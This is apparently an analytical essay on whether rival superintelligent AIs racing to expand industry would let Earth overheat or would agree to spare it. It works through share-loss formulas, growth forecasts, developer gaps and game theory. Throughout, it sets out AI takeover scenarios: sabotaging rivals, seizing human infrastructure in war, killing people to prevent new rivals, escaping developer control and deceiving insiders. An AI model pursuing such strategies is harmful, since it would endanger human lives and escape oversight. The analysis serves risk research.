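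share = 1 / (1 + 2^(*d*/*T*))

of the total. For a one-month pause, this comes to 48.6% if the doubling time is a year, 33% if it is a month and 5% if it is a week. The earlier example, in which a month's delay left one AI with 40% and the other with 60%, corresponds to a doubling time of about seven weeks.

Without the pause, the AI would have had half. The fraction of its holdings that it loses is therefore

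*L*(*d*) = 1 − 2 / (1 + 2^(*d*/*T*)) ≈ 0.35 × *d*/*T*

where the approximation holds for pauses much shorter than the doubling time. Even if industry took nearly three years to double, a month's pause would lose the AI 1% of its holdings. That is more than 600 million times what it would lose by waiting a month with no rivals. Nearly all of it is a share loss.

We can also use the formula to calculate how long an AI would wait, given the largest fraction of its resources it would give up to spare Earth.

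| Largest fraction it would give up | Wait with no rivals | Wait with an equal rival, one-year doubling | Wait with an equal rival, one-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billionth | 5.5 years | 0.09 seconds | 0.008 seconds |
| A millionth | over 5,000 years | 90 seconds | 8 seconds |
| A thousandth | over 5 million years | 1 day | 2 hours |
| A tenth | roughly 500 million years | 3.5 months | 9 days |

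A motive strong enough to make a lone AI wait for years would be too weak to make an AI in a race wait for even a second. An AI in a race would accept a month's delay only if it cared enough about people to give up several percent of everything it could have, or if its industry grew very slowly.

Christiano described one competitor getting a much larger share by going only a couple of days faster, which would require very fast growth. A two-day lead would change an even split to about 50.1% and 49.9% if the doubling time were one year, and to about 55% and 45% if it were one week.

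The delay may also be longer than a month. On the rough calculation in the last section, an AI that spared Earth might give up about seven and a half doublings, because it would move into space with a smaller industry. *d*/*T* would then be 7.5 whatever the doubling time, since slower growth would lengthen the delay in proportion, and the AI would end up with about half a percent of the total. If it let Earth warm by 6°C, it would give up four and a half doublings and end up with 4%. Otherwise, it could reduce the loss only by getting established in space early without a large industry on Earth.

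The pause might not save anyone. If one of two equal AIs stops increasing its waste heat and the other doesn't, Earth reaches any given temperature only about one doubling time later. But an AI can protect people by sheltering or uploading them, whatever its rival does to the climate.

### How fast an automated economy could double

The most detailed estimates of the doubling time come from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving. Binder starts with US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. He assumes that robots and AIs do all the work but that technology otherwise stays the same, and calculates that the economy could double roughly every year if it reinvested everything it made. Economies grow far more slowly today largely because there aren't enough workers to staff extra factories,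 so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

A race would probably push growth towards this maximum. Binder finds that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, but he expects countries and companies to reinvest most of theirs to keep up with one another. Avoiding fossil fuels would slow growth, making the doubling time closer to two years than one.

The yearly figure also assumes production methods suited to human workers and low interest rates. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder redesigns production for an economy with cheap robot labour, using only methods that exist or have existed. The redesign eliminates offices and machines built to last for decades. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment if the economy grows a billionfold in that time, because it will be a negligible part of the economy for almost all of its useful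 life. When labour is cheap and machinery is scarce, some old methods become a better deal than modern ones, such as a 1947 steel mill with many workers and little machinery. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months.

The faster figures from the last section depend on new technology. They are ten days to a month for the energy supply in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, and a few days for Davidson and Hadshar's molecular machines. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling. They place it in a sequence that starts with humans working under AI direction, then moves to self-copying machines, then to atomically precise manufacturing.

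| Estimate | Doubling time | Share after a one-month pause | Fraction of holdings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth of national economies | 30 years | 49.95% | 0.1% |
| Binder, first doubling of energy supply | 4 years | 49.6% | 0.7% |
| Binder, half of output reinvested | 20 months | 49.1% | 1.7% |
| Binder, all output reinvested | 1 year | 48.6% | 2.9% |
| Binder, redesigned production | 4 to 8 months | 46% to 48% | 4% to 9% |
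| Binder, energy supply with advanced technology | 10 days to 1 month | 11% to 33% | 33% to 78% |
| Davidson and Hadshar, nanotechnology | 3 days | 0.1% | 99.8% |

The second row comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, in which Binder models the change from today's economy to the fastest-growing one. He finds that energy production would take about four years to double the first time, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery, and about half as long the second time. But an AI that wanted to spare Earth would not have to hold back during those early years, because waste heat becomes a problem only after about six doublings of energy use. If Binder's results for the United States held for the whole world, energy use would reach that level eight to twelve years after full automation, when industry would already be doubling every year or so. Binder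 also thinks his assumption of unchanged technology would fail within a few doublings, because AI minds would by then vastly outnumber human ones. So the lower half of the table is a better guide than the upper half to what the AI would lose by holding back.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that forecasts of this kind depend on returns to additional inputs not diminishing at all, because even slightly diminishing returns would eventually slow growth. Binder's method assumes that doubling every input doubles the output, which cannot remain true forever on one planet, but the error looks small over the first several doublings. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, he estimates that mining poorer ores of copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much equipment, and that this would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77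 a year. Chips may be a bigger obstacle. A commenter on that piece argued that such a complex industry, with its long lead times, might not be able to double every year, and Binder replied that he was sceptical but had not investigated the question in detail.

The weekly figures are much less certain than the yearly ones. Binder calculates that with present methods, completely free energy would only shorten the economy's doubling time from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Every important industry, not just solar power, would have to speed up enormously. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. That doesn't settle whether the weekly figures are right, because human workers made those robots and production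 started from almost nothing. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, remarked that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

That criticism of the forecast is fair, but it barely weakens the argument about rivals. If two AIs grew no faster than national economies have in recent history, doubling every 30 years, one that paused for a month would still lose about a thousandth of its holdings, some 60 million times what it would lose with no rival. Slow growth would make the pause acceptable to an AI willing to give up a hundredth of its resources, but not to one willing to give up only a millionth.

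### Less simple races

#### Growth that speeds up

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but an automated economy may grow faster as it gets larger or its technology improves. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives an example of how this can widen a lead. Suppose one country's economy is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3% a year, which puts the leader 14 years ahead. If both follow the same path of accelerating growth, the leader stays 14 years ahead, but once economies double every two years, 14 years amounts to seven doublings. The leader's economy is then 128 times as large as the other country's and produces more than 99% of their combined output.

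A pause works the same way. An AI that lost a month while industry was doubling yearly would at first be only 6% behind. If both AIs later reached a one-week doubling time and stayed there for more than a month, the gap would widen to a factor of twenty. The final gap depends on the doubling time near the end of the race, so accelerating growth makes the argument considerably stronger.

A delay matters less if growth slows down. Forethought points out that a leader whose technology reached its limits would stop growing, and others would catch up. The leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. The formula assumes something like this happens, because it fixes the shares when the resources run out.

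#### A lasting slowdown

Some ways of sparing Earth would slow an AI's growth for years instead of stopping it for a month. If the AI grows a fraction *f* more slowly than its rival while the rival goes through *n* doublings, it falls *nf* doublings behind. A 1% slowdown over 30 doublings would leave it with 45% of the total, about the same share as after a one-month pause at a four-month doubling time.

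Avoiding fossil fuels could be much worse. Suppose one AI burns coal and gas and doubles its industry every year, while the other uses only solar and nuclear power and doubles its industry every two years. If they start out equal, after six years the second has an eighth as much industry as the first. If the race ended there, the cleaner AI would have 11% of the total. But better solar technology would close this gap, and a slowdown that applies only on Earth matters less as the AI's industry moves into space.

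A permanent slowdown of a billionth, by contrast, remains almost harmless. An AI in a race would therefore do far better to give people a tiny share of its output permanently than to stop growing for even a day.

#### Unequal starts

If an AI begins with a fraction *p* of all the industry, a pause leaves it with

share = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × 2^(*d*/*T*))

At a one-month doubling time, an AI that started with 90% and paused for a month would end up with 82%, a loss of 9% of its holdings. One that started with 10% would end up with about 5% and lose nearly half. The leader loses a smaller fraction because its rivals have less to grow from while it waits. Among equal AIs, a pause does more damage when there are more of them, because each starts with a smaller share. At a one-year doubling time, a month's pause would lose one of two equal AIs 2.9% of its holdings, and one of ten equal AIs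 5.1%.

An unequal start therefore weakens the argument for the leader and strengthens it for everyone else. But the leader needs an enormous advantage before the loss becomes negligible. If industry doubles every year, the leader would have to start with some 60 million times as much of it as its rivals combined for a month's pause to reduce its holdings by only a billionth.

Even a large lead can disappear during a long delay. Forethought imagines a company with $1 trillion worth of machines while the rest of the world has $400 trillion worth. If the company's machines doubled every month and the rest of the world's barely grew, the company would be ahead in nine months. Similarly, a rival would catch up with an AI 181 times its size if the larger AI missed seven and a half doublings.

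#### Trade and copying

If rivals trade, a larger economy no longer automatically grows faster than a smaller one, because both draw on what the other makes. Forethought thinks that a natural bargain would divide the gains so that each side's share stayed the same. An AI that held back its factories on Earth might also buy a stake in its rival's industry in space and so benefit from growth it was not carrying out itself. (A stake in the rival's factories on Earth would defeat the purpose, since those would heat the planet just as much.)

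Copying helps the slower side too, but how much is disputed. In the discussion under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* forecast, argued that if a leader's economy ran at a hundred times normal speed, people elsewhere would need months to take apart its products and work out how to make them, and by then the products would be obsolete. The essay's author replied that rivals would have their own AIs and could presumably copy a design faster than the leader could invent it. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if both sides had comparable AIs, but he thought a rival six months behind would not have comparable AIs.

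For peers separated by a month, the author's reply seems more reliable. The AI that paused its factories might not have paused its research. But copying a design doesn't copy the thousands of factories already making it, so this weakens the argument only where the lead is in technology rather than in machines and energy.

The leader could also cut off trade. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc with more than half the world's output could stop trading with everyone else and eventually outgrow them, if growth speeds up with size and the leader can keep its technology to itself. In a race between two equal AIs, a pause of any length would put the one that paused below half. Open trade makes waiting less damaging, but an AI that fell behind could not count on trade staying open.

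#### War

The share formula assumes that the slower AI keeps what it has. If the AIs fight, a small lead might decide who gets everything. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI's odds of winning equal the ratio of its industry to its rival's, raised to the tenth power. If industry doubles every year, a month's pause would reduce an AI's chance of winning from 50% to 36%. Its expected share would fall by 28%, ten times as much as in a peaceful race. If the larger industry always won, an AI evenly matched with its rival would lose everything by pausing for even a minute.

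War therefore makes the argument much stronger while it lasts, but it may not last long enough to overheat the planet. Once an AI wins, it has no rivals left, so a month's delay again loses it almost nothing. With present-day production methods, growth would take years to reach the heat limit. With a ten-day doubling time, it would take about two months, starting from today's energy use. A war that ended before then would give neither side a reason to let Earth overheat, although the fighting itself could kill a great many people.

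### What an AI at war might take from people

In Christiano's other route from conflict to mass death, an AI at war might seize land, power stations, factories or fuel that people rely on, because the AI needs them immediately. This route does not depend on overheating. Redwood Research likewise separates killing that helps an AI gain or keep power from deaths caused by industrial expansion.

Seizing infrastructure can be quicker than building it. Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which Binder uses as an example of current best practice, took 168 days to build. A captured power station may already be working. If the war will be over in a few weeks, a new station that takes six months to build would come too late to help.

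The more energy an AI already has, the less advantage it gains by seizing what humans have. Suppose two AIs each control a tenth as much energy as people use, and one takes the entire human supply. It would then have eleven times as much as its rival, a lead worth about three and a half years of growth if an AI's energy supply doubles every year. But if each AI already had 64 times as much energy as people use, taking the human supply would be worth only eight days of growth and would raise its share of the two AIs' combined energy from 50% to 50.4%. An AI fighting for its existence might still want the extra 0.4 percentage points, but it would have much less to gain than in the first case.

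Much of what people own would also be of little use to an AI. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder considers dismantling existing buildings and equipment and reusing the parts. Even with perfect recovery, this brings the first doubling of energy production forward by a few months at most, since most existing capital is either in use or things like housing. His model keeps people's consumption at or above its present level, though, a limit that an AI at war might not respect. Running existing machines around the clock has a larger effect, shortening the first doubling from 4.3 years to 2.4, and an AI could do it without taking over farms or homes.

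Land might become more valuable later, when an AI could build solar panels quickly. Binder's design for a fast-growing solar economy could double its energy supply in about 10 days if the panels and storage stood next to the factories, but would need about 16 days if the power had to travel 1,000 kilometres. If one AI covered nearby farmland while its rival used only distant deserts, the first could double its supply three times in a month and the second slightly less than twice. The AI that spared the farmland would end the month with 31% of the energy supply. It might avoid this by moving its factories to the desert, depending on what else the factories needed.

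If an AI seized farms, or the fuel and electricity used to transport food, even temporarily during a war, most of the people who depended on them could starve. An AI with a small motive to spare people might try to leave these resources alone, but a slight disadvantage in a decisive war could outweigh that motive as easily as a month's delay could.

People have some protection early on, when their infrastructure is most valuable, because robots are still scarce. Binder expects that more people might move into factory work at the start of an industrial boom. An AI that starved its workers then would be unable to use much of what it had seized. His model reaches tens of millions of robots within a few years and, with machines running around the clock, hundreds of millions by the eighth year. The risk of seizure is probably greatest between these stages, when an AI has enough robots to run captured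 power stations and factories by itself but has not yet built an industry much larger than the human one.

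## Whether an AI would face rivals of similar strength

These losses all depend on the AI having at least one rival AI of similar strength, since rivals it has already beaten are no threat. Soares expects the first superintelligence to win the race almost as soon as it begins. Christiano takes the possibility of a long conflict between AIs of similar strength much more seriously.

The rivalry also has to last until waste heat becomes a problem, which could take from two months to around a decade, depending on how fast industry grows. Two AIs that were equally strong when they became superintelligent would therefore have to stay closely matched for months or years before either had a competitive reason to let Earth overheat.

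### How close developers are now

The leading AI developers are nearly level. Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two American AI companies, shared the top score of 169, while Google's best scored 166. Epoch had estimated in September that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year, which would put Google two and a half months behind. By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which again roughly tied for first place. Both models are still well short of superintelligence. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried them on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

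AIs with similar average scores can still differ in ways that matter. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points below it in software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) likewise rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, but call it bad at software engineering. If AIs improve mainly by writing the code for their successors, a developer that leads in software engineering could pull ahead of a rival with a similar average score.

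Other developers are a few months behind the leading ones. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough computers can run the models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a proprietary model first matched each open-weight one. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights were released in November and 93 days behind on December 3. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports a similar figure for China from Mozilla.

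The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model is at least six months behind. This may be the most important of these gaps, since an AI trying to stop its rivals quickly would probably start by attacking their computers.

All these comparisons leave out companies' unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies have stronger models than the public ones and can run them with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The true lags are therefore probably longer, and someone who downloads a strong model cannot match the leading companies without data centres to run it in.

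### How a short lead could grow

Since 2024, most of the major open-weight models that Raschka lists have been two to six months behind the leader at release. But the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster, as it does with industry. If AI ability doubled every three months, a model 93 days behind the leader would be about half as capable. If it doubled every month, that model would be about an eighth as capable.

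AI progress seems to be speeding up, at least at Anthropic. A small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

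The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The drop to 1.4 might mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its competitors, but if so, it had not pulled away from OpenAI by November, at least in public models.

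In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. A model's ability depends on how much computation is used to train it and how efficiently. AI assistance mainly improves efficiency, so efficiency has to rise two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding improvements takes both labour and computers for experiments. If labour and computers matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

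If better AI keeps adding to research labour, each improvement could speed up the next. Cotra says a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. But the square-root relationship between research labour and progress also limits how fast a leader can pull ahead. If one company's AIs did ten times as much research labour as another's, and both companies had the same computers for experiments, the first company would find improvements only about three times as fast. It would also run out of easy ideas sooner.

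Even if two companies follow the same path, accelerating progress can turn a short lead into a large one. Suppose each doubling of a company's AI ability takes half as long as the one before, starting with ten months, and the second company is two months behind the first. After *t* months, the leader's ability is 20/(20 − *t*) times its starting level, and the follower's is 20/(22 − *t*) times that same level.

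| Months since the leader started | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 18 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 19 | 20 | 6.7 | 3 |
| 19.75 | 80 | 8.9 | 9 |

The formula gives infinite ability at 20 months, so real progress would have to slow down before then. If both developers reach the same limit, the follower reaches it two months after the leader and they are level again. The leader therefore has about two months to do something its rival cannot undo, such as sabotaging the rival's training or taking over its data centres.

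A two-month lead might be enough to put an AI well ahead of its rivals. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. If ten years of progress took ten months, a two-month lead would be worth two years of research at the old pace. An AI that far ahead would have a very large advantage, though nobody knows whether it would be decisive.

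### What could keep rivals level

Developers use similar chips and methods, which makes it hard for any of them to stay far ahead for long. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, are a recent example. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. The speed-up seems to come from reasoning models, which have improved two to three times as fast as other models. Other companies soon matched this large advance. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with open weights, came out 130 days after the first proprietary model to score as well.

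The next advance may not spread so quickly. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Companies that expect AI to do their research have more reason to keep their methods secret, and an AI that had escaped its developer's control would publish nothing. But rivals could use their own AIs to rediscover what the leader had found.

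Governments could also help a weaker AI survive as a rival. If a state thought its security depended on its own AI, it could guard the data centres, cut them off from outside networks and threaten to retaliate against an attack. A leading AI would then have to defeat that state's armed forces as well as its software, which might take much longer than two months. The leading AI could still get around these defences by deceiving or recruiting insiders.

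So, judging by today's gaps, there would probably be several AIs of similar strength when the first one became capable of taking over. Those gaps are much weaker evidence about whether the AIs would still be evenly matched when Earth began to overheat, which depends partly on how fast industry grows. If the heat limit is two months away, an AI two months behind could easily still be competing when Earth reaches it. If the limit is ten years away, one AI has far more time to win, and Soares's expectation of a short contest seems more likely to hold. The two sides might instead settle into a stalemate that lasted for years, as nuclear powers have done.

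### What makes two AIs rivals

Two AIs can be equally strong without being rivals. If both want exactly the same thing to happen, neither loses anything when the other gets the resources. Suppose an AI values resources held by the other at a fraction *q* of what they would be worth to it if it held them itself. If a delay then caused it to lose a fraction *L* of its resources to the other, it would lose only a fraction (1 − *q*)*L* of their original value.

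Similar goals would not always make an AI willing to accept a delay. In a race between two equal AIs whose industry doubles every year, a month's pause loses the slower one 2.9% of its holdings. If it valued its rival's resources at 99% of its own, the loss would count as only 0.03%. An AI willing to give up a thousandth of its resources would accept the pause. One willing to give up just a billionth would accept it only if it valued its rival's resources almost exactly as much as its own, to within about three parts in a hundred million.

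Copies of one model are the most likely to be this closely matched, since they start with identical weights. They may still compete if each copy wants something for itself. Two copies share a goal if both want as many theorems as possible proved, but not if each wants a high score for its own work. Copies could also become less alike if they kept learning from different experiences.

Successive versions of a model may be rivals even when one company makes both. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after Fable 5.1. Developers may be unable to give two versions the same goals if they cannot reliably give a model the goals they intend. An AI that builds its own successor faces the same problem and might delay an upgrade until it had solved it. There could therefore be more potential rivals than leading companies, although an old version would soon fall behind if progress were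 fast.

Some of those rivals might still obey people. An AI that a government had instructed to protect its citizens would avoid overheating Earth, so a misaligned AI racing against it might be able to slow down on Earth without falling behind. The argument that a race would cause mass death is strongest when at least one serious competitor has no such restraint. Whether two AIs with different goals could agree to hold back anyway is a separate question.

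### Humans as builders of another rival

Humans could not rival a superintelligence themselves, but they might build another one that could. Soares gives this in *But why would the AI kill us?* as a reason for an AI to kill people even if it has no use for their resources. He thinks killing them would be easier than making all its infrastructure robust against whatever they built next, and easier than monitoring them, since they would try to subvert the monitoring.

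The commenter who thought that several guards per person would use little energy added that the guards would be copies of AIs and robots the superintelligence already relied on everywhere else, so it would not need to invent a new kind of security for humans. Christiano similarly thought that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity much lower than one in a billion.

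This reply seems right for an AI that is firmly in control. Building a superintelligence with present methods takes large data centres, which are hard to hide, so the AI could police computers instead of watching everything people did. Published weights would give human developers a head start, but the developers would still need computers to use them. But the remaining risk could matter to an AI with a very small motive to spare people. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources could accept Christiano's estimate, but one willing to give up only a trillionth would want the chance of losing everything to be a thousand times smaller.

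Once a superintelligence has made sure that people cannot build a rival to it, it can leave Earth habitable for a month or a thousand years without increasing the danger. If it is racing other AIs, however, it falls further behind every month it leaves Earth habitable, even if people are harmless. A truce with those AIs would end the race, but the superintelligence would still fear that people might build a new rival.

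People threaten an AI most while it is still weak. It cannot watch every data centre, and other developers may be only months from building its equal. Christiano thought killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to prevail in a conflict, but that this advantage would be negligible for a very powerful one. A weak AI would still need people to run power stations and chip factories, so it might do better to shut down competing laboratories than to kill everyone. Later, a new rival would start much further behind. If industry doubled every month, an AI with a year's head start would have about 4,000 times as much industry as a rival that began at the same size.

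## Whether rival AIs would agree to spare Earth

If two evenly matched AIs both wait a month, they keep equal shares and together lose only the tiny fraction that a lone AI would lose by waiting. Even AIs that cared very little about people could therefore do better with a treaty to spare Earth, as long as each could rely on the other to keep it.

### The payoffs

Suppose two equal AIs each choose whether to pause for a month to spare Earth or rush ahead. Their industries double every week, so an AI that pauses alone ends up with about 5% of all resources and its rival with 95%. Suppose also that each AI values sparing Earth as much as an extra fraction *k* of all resources. Each would otherwise get half of all resources, so *k* is half the fraction of its own share that it would give up to spare Earth. In each cell of the table, the first AI's payoff comes first.

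| | Second AI spares Earth | Second AI rushes |
|---|---|---|
| First AI spares Earth | 0.5 + *k*, 0.5 + *k* | 0.05, 0.95 |
| First AI rushes | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The joint loss from waiting, roughly 10⁻¹¹, is too small to show in these payoffs. For any *k* above that loss, each AI would prefer that both spare Earth than that both rush. But if the second AI spares Earth, the first gets 0.95 by rushing and only 0.5 + *k* by also sparing it. If the second AI rushes, the first gets 0.5 by rushing and 0.05 by holding back. An AI that held back alone might still save people in shelters, which would raise its payoff to 0.05 + *k*. Even then, rushing would be better unless *k* were at least 0.45, close to half of everything.

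Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. In textbook versions, the players gain about as much from cooperating as from betraying a cooperator. Here, if *k* is a billionth, an AI gains 450 million times as much from betrayal as from the treaty.

A small motive is therefore enough to make an AI want a treaty but far too weak to make it keep one. An AI that pauses while its rival rushes for the whole month loses 0.45, so it should sign only if the chance of its rival doing this is below about *k*/0.45. It could reduce the risk by watching its rival and resuming the race as soon as it saw any cheating. But the threat to resume deters a cheater only if the lead it gains before anyone responds is worth less to it than *k*.

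| Value of *k* | Highest acceptable chance of betrayal | Response time needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| A billionth | 1 in 450 million | 3.5 milliseconds |
| A millionth | 1 in 450,000 | 3.5 seconds |
| A thousandth | 1 in 450 | 1 hour |
| A tenth | 18% | 4 days |

Light takes more than 3.5 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic, so two AIs that valued Earth at a billionth could not sustain a treaty just by threatening to race again, even with perfect surveillance. They would need a penalty that took away whatever a cheater had gained, which would remove the incentive to cheat at any value of *k*.

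The AIs might build all that enforcement for reasons such as avoiding a war or a wasteful race for space, though it would be odd to build it just for the sake of a billionth of their resources. If they had already made a binding division of everything beyond Earth, neither would lose any share by starting late. They would again give up only about 10⁻¹¹ of their resources by sparing Earth, and could add this to the larger treaty as a minor clause. Whether rivals could make any binding treaty therefore matters more than how much they would gain from sparing Earth.

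### Why rational rivals fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Suppose two AIs have equal chances of winning a war, and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. Each can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 of the prize from war, so both would rather accept any division that gives each of them between 40% and 60% than fight. Fearon shows that such divisions exist under very broad conditions, so an explanation of a war must show why the two sides failed to agree on one of them.

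He finds two main reasons. Each side may have private information about its strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or the sides may be unable to commit to a deal. He also considers disputes over things that seem indivisible, but doubts that many really are. Galaxies can certainly be divided. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both reasons to states racing to build superintelligence and treats commitment as the more serious problem. Commitment is probably also the more serious problem in a race between superintelligences, because no court or government could hold them to a contract.

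Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated meetings don't help, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate later. Rival AIs could face the same problem if cyberattacks let one disable another before it could respond. If the AI that attacks first has a 70% chance of winning, and each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, then each expects a surprise attack to be worth 60% of the prize, and no division can give both that much. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages this large have caused many wars between states, and thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

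He considers shifts in power more important. Suppose an AI's chance of winning a war will rise from *p*₁ now to *p*₂ in the next period and then stay there. Let δ be the weight both sides give to each period relative to the one before, so that δ is close to 1 for patient AIs. The declining AI attacks at once if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *c* is its cost of war, measured against the value of the whole prize for one period. For patient AIs, the right-hand side is almost zero, so the cost of war hardly deters them. The stronger AI will later offer no more than the weaker one could get by fighting at that point, so the weaker one would rather fight while the odds are better. It attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept".

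A treaty to spare Earth could shift power between rival AIs. Suppose two AIs have equal amounts of industry, but one has 90% of its industry on Earth and the other has 10% there. If factories on Earth stop multiplying for a month while those in space keep doubling every week, the first AI ends up with 14% of all industry. It would presumably refuse such a treaty or demand some of its rival's factories in space. European powers sometimes made similar bargains, in which one power's territorial gain entitled others to "compensation". But a transfer can also make the recipient more of a threat. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because it expected Stalin to use the advantage to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

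Private information can make a deal hard to reach even when both sides would keep it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew that its army was much better than Russia believed. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had said so, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan. An AI that had found a way into its rival's computers would have the same problem, because the rival would fix the vulnerability as soon as it heard the details. Assadi suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that zero-knowledge proofs might one day help. These are cryptographic methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An AI might use one to prove that it had a working attack without revealing how the attack worked, although nobody has shown how to do this for something as complicated as a war.

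### Hidden factories, many parties and little time

Large-scale cheating on Earth would be hard to hide. If two AIs kept their combined waste heat to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, each could use thirty times as much energy as humanity does now. A secret industry 1% as large as either AI's would use almost a third as much as humanity does, and satellites could see most of the heat. Some cheating could escape notice for a while, for example if an AI released the heat deep in the ocean. But if the honest AI's motive to spare Earth is very small, even slight cheating would make the treaty a net loss for it. If *k* is a billionth, a hidden industry of 2.4 megawatts, about the output of one wind turbine, would be enough.

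Each additional AI makes a treaty harder to keep, since any one that rushes can overheat the planet for all of them. Greenblatt points out in his notes for Redwood Research that if even some powerful AIs want to expand fast, they will unless the others coordinate with them or fight them. If ten AIs were each independently 95% likely to comply, there would be only about a 60% chance that all of them would. But the others could probably stop a small cheater. An AI with 1% as much industry as the rest combined would need almost seven doublings to match them, and they could act before then. If the cheater were about as powerful as each of them, they might have to fight the war that the treaty was meant to prevent.

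The AIs might also have little time to set up a treaty. They could presumably negotiate much faster than diplomats, but they would still have to build inspection equipment and launch satellites. At a ten-day doubling time, they would have only about two months before heat became a problem. Both could keep expanding while they prepared, so a treaty would come too late only if the planet overheated before the inspectors were ready.

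### What could hold an agreement together

Groups sometimes manage a shared resource without a government to enforce the rules. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited the number of licences, divided the fishing area into numbered spots and assigned them by lot. Each fisher moved over one spot a day, and the fishers did all the monitoring and enforcement themselves. AIs could share out Earth's capacity to shed heat in a similar way, with satellites from both sides watching the planet. They could also draw and monitor boundaries in space. Boundaries might be easier to check than growth rates, but an AI that grew faster on its own side could later cross the boundary and attack. Boundaries would therefore work best if defence were much easier than attack, which would make a slower AI less afraid of its rivals even without an agreement.

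Unlike fishers and states, AIs might also be able to read each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that such programs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even if they play only once. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. His simplest example is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both players submit it, both cooperate, but if one switches to any other program, the other player's program defects.

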